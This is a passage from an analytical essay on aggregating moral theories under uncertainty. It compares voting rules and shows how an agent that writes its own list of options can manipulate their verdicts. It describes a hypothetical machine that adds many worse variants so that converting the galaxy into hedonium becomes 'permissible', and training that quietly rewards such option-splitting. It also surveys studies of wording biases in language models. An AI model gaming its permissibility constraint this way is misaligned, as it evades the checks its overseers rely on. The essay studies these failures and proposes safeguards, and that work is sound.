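| T4: minimise deaths, but never kill civilians as a means | 4/16 | B, C, D, A |
| T5: like T4, but engineers are off limits too | 1/16 | C, D, B, A |

She then hears good arguments for T5 and raises her credence in it to 5/20. The others fall to 5/20, 3/20, 3/20 and 4/20.

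| Contest | Margin before, in sixteenths | Margin after, in twentieths |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 6 | 2 |
| A over C | 6 | 2 |
| D over A | 6 | 10 |
| B over C | 8 | 4 |
| C over D | 4 | 8 |
| B over D | 2 | −2 |

Before the change, the worst defeats are 6 for A, 6 for B, 8 for C and 4 for D, so the Simpson–Kramer method picks D. Afterwards they are 10, 2, 4 and 8, so it picks B. Two figures in the book's footnotes are wrong, but its verdicts are right. T5 ranks D above B, so becoming more confident in T5 has led to a choice that T5 ranks lower. Split Cycle also switches from D to B. The Borda rule switches from A, which T5 ranks last, to D, which T5 ranks second.

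Holliday and Pacuit defend this kind of reversal in elections, and their explanation also fits the commander's case. T5 ranks C above D and B above A. More credence in T5 therefore strengthens C's win over D from 4/16 to 8/20, which rules out D, and weakens A's win over B from 6/16 to 2/20, which readmits B. Holliday and Pacuit think a rule goes wrong only when it mishandles unequivocal support, for instance if extra voters who rank an option first make it lose. Split Cycle never does this, and it never makes an option win because extra voters rank it last.

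MacAskill and colleagues cite a proof by Hervé Moulin that every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner violates the voting version of their condition. Holliday and Pacuit point out that the proof covers only rules that always return a single winner. The uncovered set can return several, and it does better in the commander's case. Before the change, B covers C, because A is the only option that beats B, and A also beats C, so the permissible options are A, B and D. After the change, A covers B, and the permissible options are A, C and D. T5 gives no ground for complaint, because the only difference is that C, its favourite, has replaced B, its third choice.

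The uncovered set can still mishandle unequivocal support. Suppose Jason comes to give credence 0.2 to a new view that ranks the applicants A, C, B, and scales his other credences down to 0.24, 0.24 and 0.32. C now beats B by 52 to 48 and A by 56 to 44, so only C is permissible. A was permissible before, so giving credence to a view that ranks A first has made A impermissible.

How much this counts against majority rules depends on the rule they are compared with. A reversal after a change in credence at least responds to something the agent has learned, and one can trace how it came about, whereas the Borda rule can reverse its verdict because a switch moves both ways, without the agent having learned anything. Someone whose moral views shift often may still value Updating Consistency more, because she will change her credences more often than she discovers duplicate options.

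### Consistency against decisiveness

Split Cycle and the uncovered set sometimes leave several options permissible. Holliday, Norman and colleagues (2023), in *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting*, prove that rules of this kind must sometimes do so. They start from Sen's result that a person's choices amount to picking the best options according to a single relation exactly when they satisfy contraction consistency and expansion consistency. Contraction consistency conflicts with majority rule, as Jason's circle showed. Expansion consistency requires that an option permissible on each of two lists also be permissible on the combined list, and both Split Cycle and the uncovered set satisfy it.

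The theorems use only a special case. If an option is permissible on a list and is the unique winner against a newcomer when only those two are available, it must stay permissible when the newcomer joins the list. For rules that follow the majority between two options, this is the requirement about newcomers that Split Cycle meets. Suppose a rule has this property, treats equally credible theories alike, and gives no option an advantage because of its name. Holliday and colleagues prove that it can't always return a single option, even if we set aside lists on which ties or equal margins make that impossible. They also prove that it can't guarantee that the permissible set never grows when the agent adds an option that loses to one already in the set. They used automated search for part of the proof and checked the encoding with the proof assistant Lean.

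The conflict arises in Jason's case if a fourth applicant, D, beats A by 70 and B by 40 but loses to C by 10. Among A, B and C, the job goes to C. C beats D, so C must remain permissible when D applies. Among B, C and D, the job goes to D, who has the smallest defeat. D loses to C by 10, C loses to B by 20 and B loses to D by 40. D beats A, so D must remain permissible when A applies. Both C and D are therefore permissible on the full list, although Jason is more confident that C is better than D than the reverse.

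This may not matter much in practice. In Holliday and Pacuit's simulations with seven candidates and up to a few thousand voters, Split Cycle returned more than one winner in only about 1% more elections than Beat Path, a rule that violates the condition about newcomers. An agent with five theories is very different from an electorate of that size, so she could face ties more or less often. In any case, having two permissible options is a mild defect in a rule that only has to determine what she may do.

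### A parliament of theories

Newberry and Ord propose an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates negotiate, and then each votes for one option. They believe that a lottery will choose the option, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, a method called proportional chances voting. Since even a few votes change these chances, a majority has a reason to offer small minorities something in return for their votes.

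Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is ordering dinner. A theory with 40 delegates counts only human welfare and ranks the pork pie first, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. A theory with 30 delegates counts pigs but not clams and permits only the linguine. A theory with 10 counts all animals and permits only the curry, and one with 20 forbids pork and permits either of the other dishes. My Favourite Theory picks the pie, and My Favourite Option picks the linguine. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, because nobody strongly objects to it. This is a guess about how the talks would go, and a deal on the linguine looks at least as likely, since the curry is the last choice of the largest group and only ten delegates strongly object to the linguine.

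A lottery might pick an option with almost no support, so Newberry and Ord have the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. This brings vote splitting back. Suppose 60 of Alice's delegates favour the nets and 40 the meal, and the nets can be bought by card or in cash. The delegates who favour the nets don't care how their votes divide, because they believe the nets have a 60% chance either way. If they divide evenly, the meal wins with 40 votes to 30 for each way of buying the nets. Even an exact duplicate can therefore reverse the verdict. The problem is worse with two suppliers, because the 29 delegates who prefer the importer would lose something by agreeing to vote for the factory.

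Deciding by lottery removes the effect of duplicates, but then Alice has a 40% chance of buying a meal that she is 60% confident is the wrong choice. Bargaining can also make the outcome depend on bad options again. Without a deal, the delegates face a lottery over their favourites, which is the random dictator point from Abdullah's case. If they bargain to the Nash solution from there, the humans-only delegates can change how the grant is allocated by threatening to vote for the slightly improved migraine proposal.

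The parliament's verdict also depends on which decisions go into one motion. Newberry and Ord would set motions by common sense. They concede that separate motions can produce a series of decisions that every theory ranks below some other series, because a theory has the same number of delegates however much is at stake. When a motion covers more decisions, delegates can concede what matters little to them in return for what matters more. If the killing and the donation were in one motion, Jenny's delegates could trade one for the other. A single motion about her whole life would remove the problem, but nobody could work out how the vote would go. Newberry and Ord also accept that the parliament's verdicts can be cyclic, and think this is almost unavoidable if fanaticism is to be avoided.

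Majority rules also depend on how choices are bundled. Suppose an agent must decide whether to donate a kidney and whether to report a colleague, and has equal credence in three theories. The first favours doing both. The second favours donating but opposes reporting, and gives more weight to reporting. The third favours reporting but opposes donating, and gives more weight to donating. If she takes the decisions separately, two of the three theories favour each act, so she should do both. If she takes them together, doing neither beats doing both, because the second and third theories rank it higher. But doing both beats only donating, which beats doing neither, so the majorities form a cycle. All the margins are equal, so Split Cycle permits every combination.

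### The rules compared

The table shows whether each change can alter which existing options, or which kind of option, a rule permits. It assumes that the theories' verdicts stay fixed, that each theory evaluates bundled choices independently, and that a delegate who is indifferent between an option and one that dominates it votes for the better one.

| Rule | Exact duplicate | Near-duplicate | Dominated option | Bundling |
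|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness, fixed common unit | No | No | No | No |
| My Favourite Theory | No | No | No | No |
| My Favourite Option | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Approval voting, fixed lines | No | Only if a line falls between the copies | No | Yes |
| Borda rule or variance normalisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same two rules with sizes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Range normalisation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
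| Simpson–Kramer | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Split Cycle | No | No | Yes, by letting options in | Yes |
| McKelvey uncovered set | No | No | Yes, by letting options in | Yes |
| Parliament, lottery decides, no deals | No | No | No | Yes |
| Parliament, most votes decide | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

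## An agent that writes its own list of options

Most of the rules in the table above can give different verdicts on two accurate lists. Sophie finds her second list by accident, when she notices that the switch moves both ways. An agent that writes its own list can look for such details deliberately and stop when the verdict suits it.

### The acts within reach

Let *D* be a list of the agent's options, and let Perm(*D*) be the set of options that the rule permits on that list. Call a list admissible if it is accurate, its options exclude one another and cover what the agent can do, and no theory's ranking of any two acts depends on it. If one entry covers several versions of an act, suppose that it stands for the version the agent would ordinarily carry out. An agent that may use any admissible list can get permission for every act in the union of the sets Perm(*D*), which means every act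 that the rule permits on at least one admissible list. The intersection contains only the acts that the rule permits on every admissible list.

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, use the same union to study people whose choices depend on a "frame", which is information that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives, such as the order of names on a ballot. The union contains everything a person would choose from a given set under at least one frame, which is what an observer who can't see the frame would record. In their models, the frame is part of the situation the person faces, whereas here the agent picks it.

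Sophie's case shows how much that is worth under the Borda rule.

| Sophie's list | Do nothing | Flick | Push | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One way to do each | 40 | 50 | −90 | Flick |
| Two ways to flick | 60 | 50 each | −160 | Do nothing |
| Two ways to flick, two ways to push | 80 | 120 | −160 each | Flick |

If Sophie wants permission to do nothing, she should look for more ways to flick the switch, and if she wants permission to flick it, she should look for more ways to push the man. Three ways of pushing are enough to permit flicking even if her list already has four ways of doing nothing. No description of her situation permits pushing, because flicking the switch Pareto-dominates it. Across all descriptions, the union of the permissible sets therefore contains doing nothing and flicking, and the intersection is empty.

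### Which options can win

Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2014), in *Cloning in Elections*, ask the same question from the point of view of a campaign manager who can add clones of any candidate. Each voter ranks the clones next to one another, in some order. Under the Borda rule, the manager can make a losing candidate win, given a favourable ordering of the clones, if and only if there is no rival whom every voter prefers to that candidate.

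The proof relies on the effect that helped Alice's nets when she listed a worse version with a delivery charge. Each worse copy of the manager's candidate gives that candidate a point from every voter, but gives a rival a point only from the voters who prefer the rival. If at least one voter prefers the manager's candidate to that rival, each copy narrows the rival's lead, and enough copies eliminate it.

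The judge, Julia, has three options, and the Borda rule permits only a retrial. But she could add two more to her list. She could convict the defendant and read out the verdict needlessly slowly, or convict him and misspell his name in the record. Suppose every theory ranks these two acts just below an ordinary conviction.

| Julia's list | Convict | Retrial | Acquit | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
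| Three verdicts | −60 | 68 | −8 | Retrial |
| Two worse ways of convicting added | 140 | 128 | 52 | Convict |
| Two worse ways of acquitting added | −120 | 144 | 192 | Acquit |

Every entry on the list describes something Julia could always have done. By choosing which details to write down, she can make any of the three verdicts permissible, including convicting a man she is very confident is innocent.

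An agent that writes its own list of options can make the option favored by a very low-credence theory win. Suppose a machine bound by Bostrom's permissibility constraint has credence 0.99 in a theory that forbids killing people and 0.01 in hedonistic consequentialism. It can leave humanity alone or convert the galaxy into hedonium. With only these two options, leaving humanity alone scores 98 and conversion scores −98. The machine then lists 99 more ways of converting the galaxy, each slightly more painful than the one before, so that both theories rank them below the original conversion plan. That plan now wins by 9,802 to 9,800. In general, when there is one rival theory, the option favored by a theory with credence *p* wins if the agent adds more than 1/*p* − 2 such variants.

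A campaign manager has a harder job, because voters decide how to order the clones. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, three voters rank the candidates *a*, *c*, *b*, *d*, and a fourth ranks them *d*, *c*, *b*, *a*. Candidate *a* beats *c* by 9 points to 8. If the manager clones *c* and the voters order the clones at random, each extra clone raises the average score of *c*'s clones by only 2 points, while *a* gains 3. The manager should instead replace *b*, which all four voters rank directly below *c*, with three clones of *b*. Then *c* beats *a* by 16 to 15, whatever order the voters put the clones in. An agent that knows its own moral theories needs this trick less, because it can make a copy worse on every theory by adding some pointless harm.

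My Favourite Option corresponds to plurality voting, in which cloning can elect any candidate whom at least one voter ranks first, provided that the voters disagree enough about which clone of each rival is best. An agent can look for similar disagreements among moral theories by describing its options in more detail. Eventually, each theory may favour a version of an option that no other theory favours. My Favourite Option then permits whatever the likeliest theory ranks first, just as My Favourite Theory does.

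Under the Simpson–Kramer method, cloning can also make any undominated candidate win in principle, but only if the voters disagree about the clones in a circular pattern, so that each clone loses to another by a large margin. This is very unlikely to happen by chance. Elkind and colleagues tested the most extreme pattern, in which every clone has another clone that all but at most one voter prefer to it. When five voters ordered 20 clones at random, the pattern appeared once in a million trials. With seven voters, it never appeared. An agent would have to find details on which its theories already disagree in this way, since it can't control how they rank the options.

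### Controlling the agenda

An agent that compares its options two at a time can also choose the order. Political scientists have studied this power since the 1970s, and the best-known result is in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey 1976). Voters choose among policies that differ along at least two dimensions, such as tax rates and defence spending, and each new policy faces the winner of the previous vote. Unless some policy can beat or tie with every other, which is very rare, someone who controls the agenda can lead the voters from any policy to any other. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) extended this result to much more general preferences. The final policy can be Pareto-dominated, which can't happen through cloning under the Borda rule.

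Jason's choice among applicants whose majorities go in a circle is an example. Suppose there is a fourth applicant, D, who is just like A but wants a slightly higher salary, so every view ranks D directly below A. Jason starts with A and compares A with C, who wins 70 to 30. He then compares C with B, who wins 60 to 40, and B with D, who wins 70 to 30. He hires D, although every view he takes seriously ranks A higher.

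Committees are vulnerable to this. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) describe how their flying club chose a fleet of aircraft. Earlier meetings had narrowed the options from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly, and the club planned to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. In an earlier version of the work, Levine and Plott (1975) applied their theory to a real decision and tested it in several series of experiments. They concluded that controlling only the agenda seems to be enough to control a group's decision in some circumstances, but they did not yet know how wide a range.

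*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) lists what the agenda setter needs in McKelvey's result. The setter must know everyone's preferences and be free to choose the order of proposals and add as many as necessary. The voters must vote sincerely even when they are almost indifferent. Moving them from a central policy to an extreme one usually takes an impractically long agenda, or one that swings wildly from one kind of policy to another. A legislature wouldn't accept such an agenda, but a machine could make thousands of comparisons before it acts.

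### The reply that theories cannot lie

Voting theorists often recommend majority rules because they resist manipulation, meaning that voters rarely gain by misreporting their preferences. MacAskill and colleagues give this advantage no weight under moral uncertainty, because the agent knows how each of her theories ranks her options, so a theory's stated preferences can't differ from its true ones.

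They are right about the theories. But Tideman won his class election by putting Charlotte on the ballot, without lying about whom he preferred. Julia doesn't have to lie either, because all of her lists of options are true.

Moral theories give the list's author more power because their preferences are known and their votes are sincere, as McKelvey's agenda setter requires. Voters who know the whole agenda in advance can protect themselves by voting against a proposal they like if it would lead to something worse. Feld and colleagues report that Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved in 1984 that such voters limit the setter to policies that the status quo doesn't cover. A theory's ranking doesn't take later votes into account. The agent could do so on behalf of its theories, but the agent is also the one who sets the agenda.

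### How a favourable list could come about

If the rule forbids the act that would best achieve an agent's goal, the agent could deliberately search for a description of its options under which the rule permits that act. The search need not be difficult. When each additional copy of an option has the same cost, Elkind and colleagues can calculate the lowest-cost way to make a given option a possible Borda winner in time proportional to the size of the problem. The calculation becomes computationally hard when different copies have different costs. An agent that only has to write another line to add a copy needs almost no effort for any copy.

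Training could produce the same result without any such search. Suppose a system describes each of Sophie's three acts in one or two versions at random, so that it is equally likely to write any of eight lists. The Borda rule permits flicking the switch on five of those lists. The trainers want the five people to survive, so they reward the system only when it flicks the switch with the rule's permission. If training eventually leaves only the rewarded lists, in equal proportions, four of the five will contain two ways to push the man, compared with half of the original eight. The system has learned to split pushing into two versions more often, though it never pushes the man. This can happen without the system understanding why the split works, and the trainers see it act only with the rule's permission.

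A list can also be lopsided because of how the agent thinks. A judge who has spent all morning planning a conviction may write down three ways of convicting, along with a retrial and an acquittal. That is the second list in Julia's table, and it permits conviction. One of Salant and Rubinstein's models describes a simpler kind of inattention, in which a person can consider only a limited number of alternatives. Suppose she thinks of *x* first, then *y*, then *z*, but likes *z* best and *x* least. If she can consider only two, she chooses *y*. Without *x*, she would have considered *y* and *z*, and chosen *z*.

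A list skewed by inattention may favour an act that the agent doesn't want. Someone who plans to flick the switch is likely to think about how to do it and notice that it moves both ways. Listing the two directions as separate options makes the Borda rule permit only doing nothing. Lists that an agent skews deliberately always favour its goal, and lists skewed by training favour whatever the trainers rewarded. To find out why a system's lists were lopsided, we could change its goal while keeping its options the same and see whether the lists changed.

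### Why an agent might not want to do this

MacAskill and colleagues define one option as more appropriate than another if a rational and morally conscientious agent, with the same options and beliefs, would prefer it. Such an agent has no obvious reason to choose a description of her options to get the verdict she wants. Suppose Julia wants to do the right thing and discovers that adding two clumsy ways of convicting to her list would change the Borda verdict. This gives her a reason to distrust the Borda rule, but no reason to convict or acquit.

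This is a good answer to the worry about deliberate manipulation by an agent whose main aim is to act permissibly. It doesn't help with training or inattention, which don't depend on what the agent wants. Nor does it cover an agent for which permissibility is only a constraint. On Bostrom's proposal, the machine's goal is to carry out humanity's extrapolated volition, and it needs its actions to be permissible in order to pursue that goal. Such an agent could manipulate its options from entirely benevolent motives. If Sophie cares about the five people on the track, she has an excellent reason to list each way of pushing a large man as a separate option.

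Good motives also don't determine which list an agent should use. Under the Borda rule, what is permissible isn't settled until Sophie picks a list, so her wish to do what is permissible gives her no reason to prefer one accurate list over another. She could choose without looking at the verdicts first, but then the result would depend on whatever first came to mind.

### Choosing a list is also a choice

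One could reply that writing a list is an act, so the rule should judge it too. Julia would then need permission to use the list that permits conviction. Some theories may treat writing a list to get a desired verdict as a kind of dishonesty and condemn it. Utilitarianism would approve of it if it saved lives. The rule must take these judgements into account too, and the agent now has to choose among lists.

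Suppose that theories judge the use of a list only by the act it leads to. Sophie's first list leads to flicking the switch, and her second leads to doing nothing. When the rule compares the two lists, doing nothing wins by 60 to 40, so she should use the second. Considering more lists doesn't change this, because flicking wins only when pushing is also compared, and no list leads to pushing. In Sophie's case, the regress stops after one step, but she lets five people die.

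Jason can't settle which list of options to use by applying the Borda rule to the lists themselves, because the result depends on which lists he considers. With one entry for each applicant, the rule picks C. If he lists two starting dates for B, it picks A, and if he lists four for C, it picks B. If he considers these three lists, the rule picks the one that leads to C. But listing five starting dates for C also leads to B. If he adds that list, two of the four lead to B, and the rule picks the one that leads to A. To decide which lists to consider, he has to choose among sets of lists, where the same problem can arise again.

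In Julia's case, a retrial beats both of the other verdicts head to head, so it wins however many lists lead to each verdict. The result changes if she adds two options: writing the list that permits conviction while wasting one sheet of paper, and writing it while wasting two. Every theory ranks these slightly below using that list without waste. With both included, the rule selects using the list that permits conviction, by 140 to 128.

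An agent has to stop evaluating lists at some point, and it then uses a list that it hasn't evaluated with the rule. It could look for a self-supporting list, which is one that the rule recommends when the agent compares lists. Sophie's second list passes this test. Jason has a self-supporting list for C if he considers one list for each applicant, and one for A if he considers the extra list that leads to B, so the test gives him no more guidance than the rule did.

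### Who should write the list

People could write the list to prevent the machine from choosing the descriptions, but this would limit it to options they have thought of, and much of the reason for building such a machine is that it might think of others. If the machine instead proposes options for people to approve, it can propose three ways of convicting the defendant. Somebody then has to notice that they are nearly the same, merge them, and decide how each theory should rank the merged option. Priya's study records showed that this last step can determine the verdict.

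It may work better to have one system write the list of options without knowing the goal of a second system, which applies the rule to that list. This would stop deliberate manipulation as long as the two systems can't communicate and don't share a goal. It wouldn't stop the effect of training if both systems are rewarded for the same completed plans, and it wouldn't address inattention.

Another limit comes from parliamentary procedure. Feld and colleagues note that Anglo-American legislatures normally vote on the status quo last, so nothing can pass unless it beats the status quo. If Jason had to compare the last surviving option with A, he could end up only with A or C, and not with the overpriced applicant D, because every view prefers A to D. Under this procedure, a machine would have to compare its final choice with a fixed default, such as leaving things as they are. This would protect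 against a plan that most of its credence opposes. But it would also favour the default whenever the majorities form a cycle, and some theories deny that leaving things as they are is harmless.

People who write lists or set defaults can come under pressure. Anesi and Yu (2025), in *No Way Out*, study committees that vote repeatedly on policies and learn about each policy by trying it. They call a committee agenda-independent if changing the agenda can never change its choices, which requires that one policy always beats all the others head to head. In their example, a committee left alone would adopt a policy in two of three periods. If an interest group forces the policy through in the first period, the committee learns different things and may adopt it only that once. They prove that forcing a policy through an agenda-independent committee never reduces the number of times the committee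 adopts it. Protecting a committee from its agenda setter therefore makes it less risky for interest groups to pressure the committee. The result applies only loosely to people who write lists for a machine, since moral theories don't gain credence from trials the way policies do.

### Fixing the sizes in advance

A fixed measure would stop Sophie from changing the verdict by splitting the switch, but it doesn't completely stop Julia. Suppose that convicting, ordering a retrial and acquitting each have size 1/3, however many versions of them she lists. Adding worse ways of convicting then no longer makes it permissible for her to convict. But if the worse ways of acquitting take up more than 76% of acquittal's size, she can still make acquittal win by listing them separately, because the measure fixes only their size and she still chooses whether to list them.

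An agent that sets the measure can also get either verdict in Sophie's case, because the answer depends on whether the push takes up more than 2/7 of the total size. People could set the sizes long before anyone knows which decisions will arise, which would make it hard to choose them to produce a particular verdict. But they couldn't do this for acts nobody had imagined, and a superintelligent machine might spend most of its time choosing among those.

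### Permission under every description

The most cautious safeguard allows an act only if the rule permits it under every admissible description, so an agent would gain nothing by shopping for a favorable one. But in Sophie's case, this safeguard permits nothing, because the rule forbids flicking the switch under one list and doing nothing under another.

How often this happens depends on which descriptions are admissible. The table compares an agent that may add only exact duplicates, which every theory ranks equal to the originals, with an agent that may also add slightly worse versions.

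| Case | Permissible on some list, exact duplicates only | Permissible on some list, worse versions too | Permissible on every list, exact duplicates only | Permissible on every list, worse versions too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophie | Do nothing, flick | Do nothing, flick | None | None |
| Julia | Retrial | Convict, retrial, acquit | Retrial | None |
| Jason | A, B, C | A, B, C | None | None |

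The last column follows a general pattern. Suppose that every theory ranks all the options without ties and that an agent can list as many worse versions as it likes. By the theorem about cloning, any undominated option wins on some list, and adding one more worse copy of it makes it the only winner. So if two options are undominated, neither wins on every list. The Borda rule then no longer weighs the theories against each other as it was supposed to. If an act must be permitted under every description, the rule permits it only when all the theories rank it first, in which case the agent didn't need a rule. If the agent may use any description it likes, it can get permission for every undominated act.

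The agent also needs a default for cases where no option is permissible. It might shut down or ask for help, but on Sophie's list, shutting down amounts to doing nothing, and five people die. That may sometimes be the right default, but it is odd to call it cautious when utilitarianism, with 40% credence, ranks it last.

A compromise would permit an act if the rule permits it on most admissible lists. Of the eight lists with one or two versions of each act, five permit flicking. But if only doing nothing can have more than one version, up to a maximum of four, then one of the four possible lists permits flicking. Deciding which lists to count, and how much each should count, is the problem of sizes again.

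The agent could also use a rule that ignores duplicates, such as Split Cycle. It would then gain nothing by copying options, but it would still decide which choices to bundle together. In the earlier case of the kidney and the colleague, an agent who would rather keep her kidney can permissibly do so by considering both decisions at once, because Split Cycle then permits every combination. Expected choiceworthiness with a fixed common unit prevents the agent from gaining by bundling as well as by copying, as long as each theory values the two choices independently. The exchange rate between the theories then has to come from a source other than the agent. Changing that rate was enough to reverse the verdict between Up and Down, so an agent that controlled it could change what is permissible without rewriting its list.

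## What has been measured in AI systems

Language models change their moral verdicts when someone words the same choice differently. The verdict in Sophie's case also depends on how the options are written down, but the causes differ because developers haven't programmed the models to apply the Borda rule or any other rule for moral uncertainty.

### The same two options in other words

In an example from 404 Media, you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. A typical model answers "no" when you ask whether to leave the call and help, and "no" again when you ask whether to stay on the call rather than help.

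Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 Americans 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good. In the dilemmas, the models recommended doing nothing more often than people did, and they tended to answer "no" whether that meant acting or doing nothing. Both biases persisted in a second study with reworded dilemmas and in a third with everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum.

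A final study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot had both biases, but the version without fine-tuning and one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments had neither. In *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), Maier attributed the biases to training the model towards what its company and users considered good behaviour. Training can therefore make a model's verdicts depend on wording even if nobody wants that.

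A single yes-or-no question can't show whether a model answered "no" because of the word itself, its position among the options, or the verdict it expresses. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these three influences in 1.35 million trials, using 20 dilemmas and ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Huang asked the models both whether they approved of an act and whether they opposed it, listed the answers in both orders, and also replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Each bias is scored from −1 to 1, and a model that always answers "no" scores −1 on the ordinary test.

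| Model, reasoning off | Bias on the ordinary test | Part due to the word | Part due to the position | Pull towards the affirmative verdict, neutral labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

On the ordinary test, Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" at least 91% of the time, both when asked whether it approved and when asked whether it opposed, though Huang notes that some of this model's data are missing. Luna would pass the ordinary test, but with neutral labels it still tended to pick whichever answer affirmed the question.

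Every configuration Huang tested had at least one such bias. The biases were largest on dilemmas where the model rated the two acts about equally, and vanished where it clearly favoured one.

More reasoning reduced some biases but not others. At maximum reasoning, the position bias of Claude Sonnet 4.6 shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, but its word bias remained. Luna's pull towards the affirmative fell from 0.42 to 0.22 as its reasoning effort rose. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released new models, which may behave differently.

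Letting the models answer in their own words worked better than asking yes-or-no questions. Huang had a second model record which act was chosen in each answer. The models made a clear choice in 97.5% of 23,035 answers, and two judge models agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored. These choices also fitted the models' numerical ratings of the acts, with a median correlation of 0.87. So the models had fairly stable views on these dilemmas, and the yes-or-no format distorted them.

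Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' judgements also changed when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models can't be upheld.

### Longer lists

Fewer experiments change the list of options. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, added two options to each of 307 dilemmas, about half from film plots and half about situations an AI agent might face. One new option was a compromise between the original two, and the other changed the terms of the conflict. People and most of the 15 models chose the compromise more often than any other option.

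That doesn't violate contraction consistency, because a new option may be better. A violation would require someone to switch from one original option to the other when the new ones appear, and overall shares can't reveal such switches. The values behind the choices did shift. In the film dilemmas, the share of GPT-5's choices expressing freedom fell by 7.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for people.

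Choi and colleagues also compared options by author. People wrote the extra options for 164 dilemmas and GPT-5 wrote them for 143.

| Who chose | Chose an extra option written by people | Chose an extra option written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |
| All 15 models, on average | 41.0% | 82.0% |

A model that writes its own list of options may favour the ones it adds. The other models favoured GPT-5's options almost as strongly as GPT-5 did, so the preference probably comes from something that machine-written options have in common. But the two groups of options were written for different dilemmas, which may explain part of the gap between them.

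Removing an option can also change the probabilities a model gives to the others. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) put questions from the World Values Survey to language models. In its example, a model asked how important family is might give "very important" a probability of 84% and "not very important" 7%. If the answer "not at all important", which had almost no probability, were removed, the figures might be 75% and 15%.

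The most careful test of this kind used no moral questions. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) made 299,463 calls to Jev, a commercial model that sorts texts into categories and returns a probability for each. They tested another of the conditions called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which requires that the ratio between two options' probabilities not depend on the rest of the list. Every kind of added option changed the ratio between the right answer and its strongest rival, typically by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. With 255 options, the typical factor was about 2.8.

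This condition conflicts with clone independence. Suppose a model gives the meal and the nets a probability of 1/2 each, and someone lists the nets twice. If the ratios stay fixed, each entry gets 1/3, and the nets have 2/3 in total. When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong answer, fixed ratios would have cut the right answer's probability from about 66% to 49%. Jev kept it at 64%, so it largely treated the paraphrase as a copy. A smaller model that scores each option separately kept the ratios almost fixed, so the paraphrase took probability from the right answer.

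When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option, its probabilities no longer depended on the list. But choosing the option with the strongest "yes" was right 8.7 percentage points less often than choosing from the whole list. Presenting the alternatives together apparently gives Jev useful information, which a system loses if it scores each option in isolation.

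*Rigel-Ladon* (2026) repeated the test on two versions of an open model, and the ratios shifted again. In 22 to 38% of the errors on longer lists, the right answer was a Condorcet winner, meaning it beat every other option when the model compared them two at a time.

### Near-duplicates in training data

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. An annotator sees two answers to a question and picks the better one. From many of these choices, an algorithm learns a reward function, which gives each answer a number, and developers then train the model to produce answers with high rewards. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that near-duplicate answers can distort this reward function.

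The standard algorithm assumes that an annotator prefers answer *x* to answer *y* with probability e^r(*x*) ÷ (e^r(*x*) + e^r(*y*)), where r is the reward. It picks the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely, with a penalty for large rewards. Earlier research had shown that these rewards rank answers by their average win rate against all the answers in the data. This is essentially the Borda rule, with annotators in place of moral theories.

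Procaccia and colleagues tested this with the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions that focused on romance, art or food, and then simulated three types of annotator.

| Share of annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40% | Romance, art, food |
| 30% | Food, romance, art |
| 30% | Art, food, romance |

In the first set of 1,000 comparisons, the descriptions came from these three topics, and romance earned the highest reward. In the second set, a quarter of the descriptions were about restaurants, which duplicated the food topic. Art earned the highest reward in that set, although the annotators' tastes were the same.

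These rankings have the same structure as Jason's three moral views, with romance in place of applicant C, art in place of A and food in place of B. The Borda scores therefore predict the result.

| Topic | Three topics | Restaurants added | Restaurants added, sharing food's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 20 | 0 | 6⅔ |
| Art | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Food | −20 | −20 | −6⅔ |
| Restaurants | | −20 | −6⅔ |

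Romance loses to food by 20, and the copy makes it lose twice, whereas art beats food by 40 and now wins twice.

The paper's correction gives each answer a weight. Answers are points in a space where similar texts lie close together, and an answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. The algorithm multiplies each comparison by the weights of both answers. The paper illustrates this with a square with sides of length 1 and answers at three of its corners, then adds a near-copy of the third answer.

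| Answer | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| Near-copy at (0.9, 1) | | 0.395 |

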